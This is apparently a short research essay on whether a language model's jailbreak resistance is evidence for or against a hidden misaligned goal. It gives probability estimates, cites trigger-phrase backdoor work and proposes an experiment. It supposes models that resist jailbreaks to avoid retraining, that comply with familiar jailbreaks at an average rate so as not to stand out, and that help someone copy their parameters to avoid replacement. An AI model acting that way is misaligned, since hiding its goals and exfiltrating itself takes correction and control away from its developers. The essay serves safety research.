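A model with a hidden goal may be harder to jailbreak than one without. It would have a reason to refuse, because helping strangers build weapons would rarely serve its goal and would be likely to attract its developer's attention and lead to more training. If such a model were half as likely to comply with a request it judged harmful (0.4 instead of 0.8), then seeing a model comply would lower the probability that it has a hidden goal from 5% to about 2.6%. On this assumption, jailbreaks are slight evidence against a hidden goal, and strong resistance is slight evidence for one.

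But a motive to resist jailbreaks does not make a model able to resist them. A nonsense string may disrupt its refusals regardless of its goals, and a role-play prompt may replace the character that has the goal. A hidden goal would help most against persuasion, where the model can consider what the user is trying to do. It could even make the model more willing to comply with certain requests. A model with the goal of avoiding replacement might refuse to help with a bomb but readily help someone who offered to copy its parameters to another computer.

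A model with a hidden goal also has little reason to stand out. If familiar jailbreaks sometimes work on most models of its generation, it can occasionally comply with them too without raising suspicion. An average jailbreak record would then be as uninformative about hidden goals as a very good one.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model's record against jailbreaks indicates how misaligned it is. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the more capable Qwen models resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on misalignment, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not show the same pattern. Su and colleagues trained models to turn malicious after a trigger phrase. A model like these could do well on a jailbreak test that did not include the phrase.

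Researchers could test for the difference more directly by training a hidden goal into one copy of a model but not another, then attacking both with their classifiers switched off. If the copy with the goal resisted persuasion better but did no better against nonsense strings, that would suggest the goal gave it a reason to refuse. A developer who chose between models by their resistance to persuasion might then choose the one with the hidden goal.
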